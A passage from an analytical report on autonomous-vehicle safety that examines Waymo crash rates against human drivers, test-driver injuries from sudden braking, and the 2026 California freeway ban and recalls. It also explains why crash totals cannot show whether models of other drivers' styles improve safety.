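The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo. Its cars drove mostly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, where traffic may be easier. The Phoenix comparison may instead favour Waymo. Arizona's reporting threshold was \$300 of damage, compared with \$1,000 in California and Texas, so Phoenix's human total probably includes more minor crashes.

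Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to be hurt. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's own research found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over more than 220 million driverless miles. Other AV companies do not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

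### Who hits whom

An early explanation for why people so often rear-ended AVs was that AVs did not fit local driving habits. An AV might surprise the driver behind by braking or waiting where a person would have kept going. If this happened often enough, people would rear-end AVs more often per mile than they rear-end each other.

Teoh and colleagues' figures allow a rough test. The first two rows below cover only two-vehicle crashes, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

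| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower | 55% to 88% lower |
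| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 13 times, and Waymos rear-ended other vehicles twice. This imbalance exists mainly because Waymos rarely hit the car ahead. Per mile, people rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end each other, or less often, so the imbalance does little to support the early explanation.

The explanation could still be right about minor bumps. Across all the companies, Teoh and colleagues judged only 53 of 262 front-to-rear incidents serious enough to report. A bump to an AV that hesitated at a green light would probably be among the other 209, and there is no good count of similar bumps between human drivers. Opposite effects can also offset each other in an average. A Waymo may prevent some rear-end crashes by slowing early and gently, and cause others by stopping without a visible reason.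 Of the 64 Waymos, 28 were stationary just before the crash, but the published figures do not separate those waiting at a red light from those that had stopped unexpectedly.

Some individual cases do fit the explanation. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to The Washington Times (2024), NHTSA had received two reports of Zoox vehicles braking suddenly and motorcycles hitting them from behind.

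Counting who was to blame does not settle the question either. In their IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Both reviews relied on reports that companies submit to the regulator, and nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study were partly redacted. More importantly, a driver who hits a suddenly braking car is often blamed for following too closely, so an AV can rarely be blamed for crashes and still be hard for the drivers behind it to predict.

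### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Crash statistics also exclude hard braking that does not end in a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace-safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch. Sudden braking and swerving injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox at least 24 times in 2024 and 2025, with injuries including whiplash and sprains. Eleven of the 2025 injuries were at Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

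Another driver's behaviour is rarely the cause in the accounts that give one. Zoox test drivers said that in July 2026 their vehicles still braked too hard when the software wrongly detected something on the road. One employee said the whole system sometimes shut down, which made the vehicle brake abruptly even at high speed. A Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work, though braking hard may have been the right decision.

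A better model of aggressive and conservative drivers would not correct a false detection or a system failure. These events still affect other drivers, because someone following the AV sees it brake and cannot tell why. The records do not include mileage, so they do not show how common the problem is. They also describe supervised testing, so they may not reflect what passengers experience in the driverless service.

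### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

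The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once earlier in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

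On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The last three followed a 6 November software update meant to reduce the problem, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy at the end of the month. It had already filed a recall in June over driving at speed in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

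The other November recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

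NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too soon. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the problem, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

The table sorts these events by whether they involve the behaviour of other drivers.

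| Event | What went wrong | Does it concern other drivers? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | The AV entered lanes closed for construction | No |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | The AV tried to pass police who were holding traffic back | Yes, but their intention, not their style |
| Officer directing traffic | The AV lost sight of the officer | No |
| School buses | The AV did not wait for the signals to end | Mostly no, because the law sets the response |
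| Test drivers' injuries | False detections, system failures and unexplained braking | Rarely, in the published accounts |
| Zoox and motorcycles | The AV braked suddenly in front of riders | Yes, because the riders had to anticipate the AV |

The traffic break comes closest to the problem that style models address, but such a model might have made things worse. CMetric, for example, treats repeated weaving as a sign of aggressive driving, so it could classify the patrol car as aggressive even though the officer was weaving to keep everyone back. As Hogan argues, driving is partly social, and people improvise order when the usual rules stop applying, so a driver's habits are only a small part of what an AV has to account for.

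The school-bus report also mentions that Waymo designed its software with features to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles. Such features have to determine when waiting is worse than moving. A company that makes its cars less hesitant therefore needs to check that they still wait when the law requires it, even if moving would be more convenient for everyone nearby.

### Why crash totals cannot isolate the effect of a style model

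AV companies rarely publish the models they use to predict other drivers, so outsiders usually don't know whether a fleet estimates driving style, or when its method changed. Comparisons with human drivers also make it hard to tell whether estimating style makes AVs safer, because the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins attributed the company's safety record to fewer crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". An AV that keeps a long gap and reacts quickly will seldom hit the car ahead, even if its software models all drivers the same way.

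Comparing a fleet with its own past avoids the human benchmark but has other problems. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Even if Waymo had introduced a new model of driving styles between those years, the fall would not show that the model prevented crashes. The two rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The mix of driving also changed, with Phoenix's share of the miles dropping from 71% to 52%. New sensors, maps and planning software could lower the rate too, even without a better model of other drivers.

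Small improvements would take a lot of driving to detect. If a style model prevented one crash in ten, at 1.28 crashes per million miles, a company would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles with the model and another 1.2 billion without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The combined distance is more than ten times the 220 million miles in Waymo's own safety research. If the model instead halved the number of times people hit the AV from behind, about 190 million miles with the model and the same distance without it would be enough.

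A company could learn faster by randomly assigning the two versions to cars in the same cities and months, then comparing events much more common than crashes, such as hard braking and abandoned lane changes. The trial would also need to include motorways, because most of the simulations and planners described earlier deal with motorway merging or lane changing. The IIHS study excluded motorways, and Waymo has stopped driving on them.
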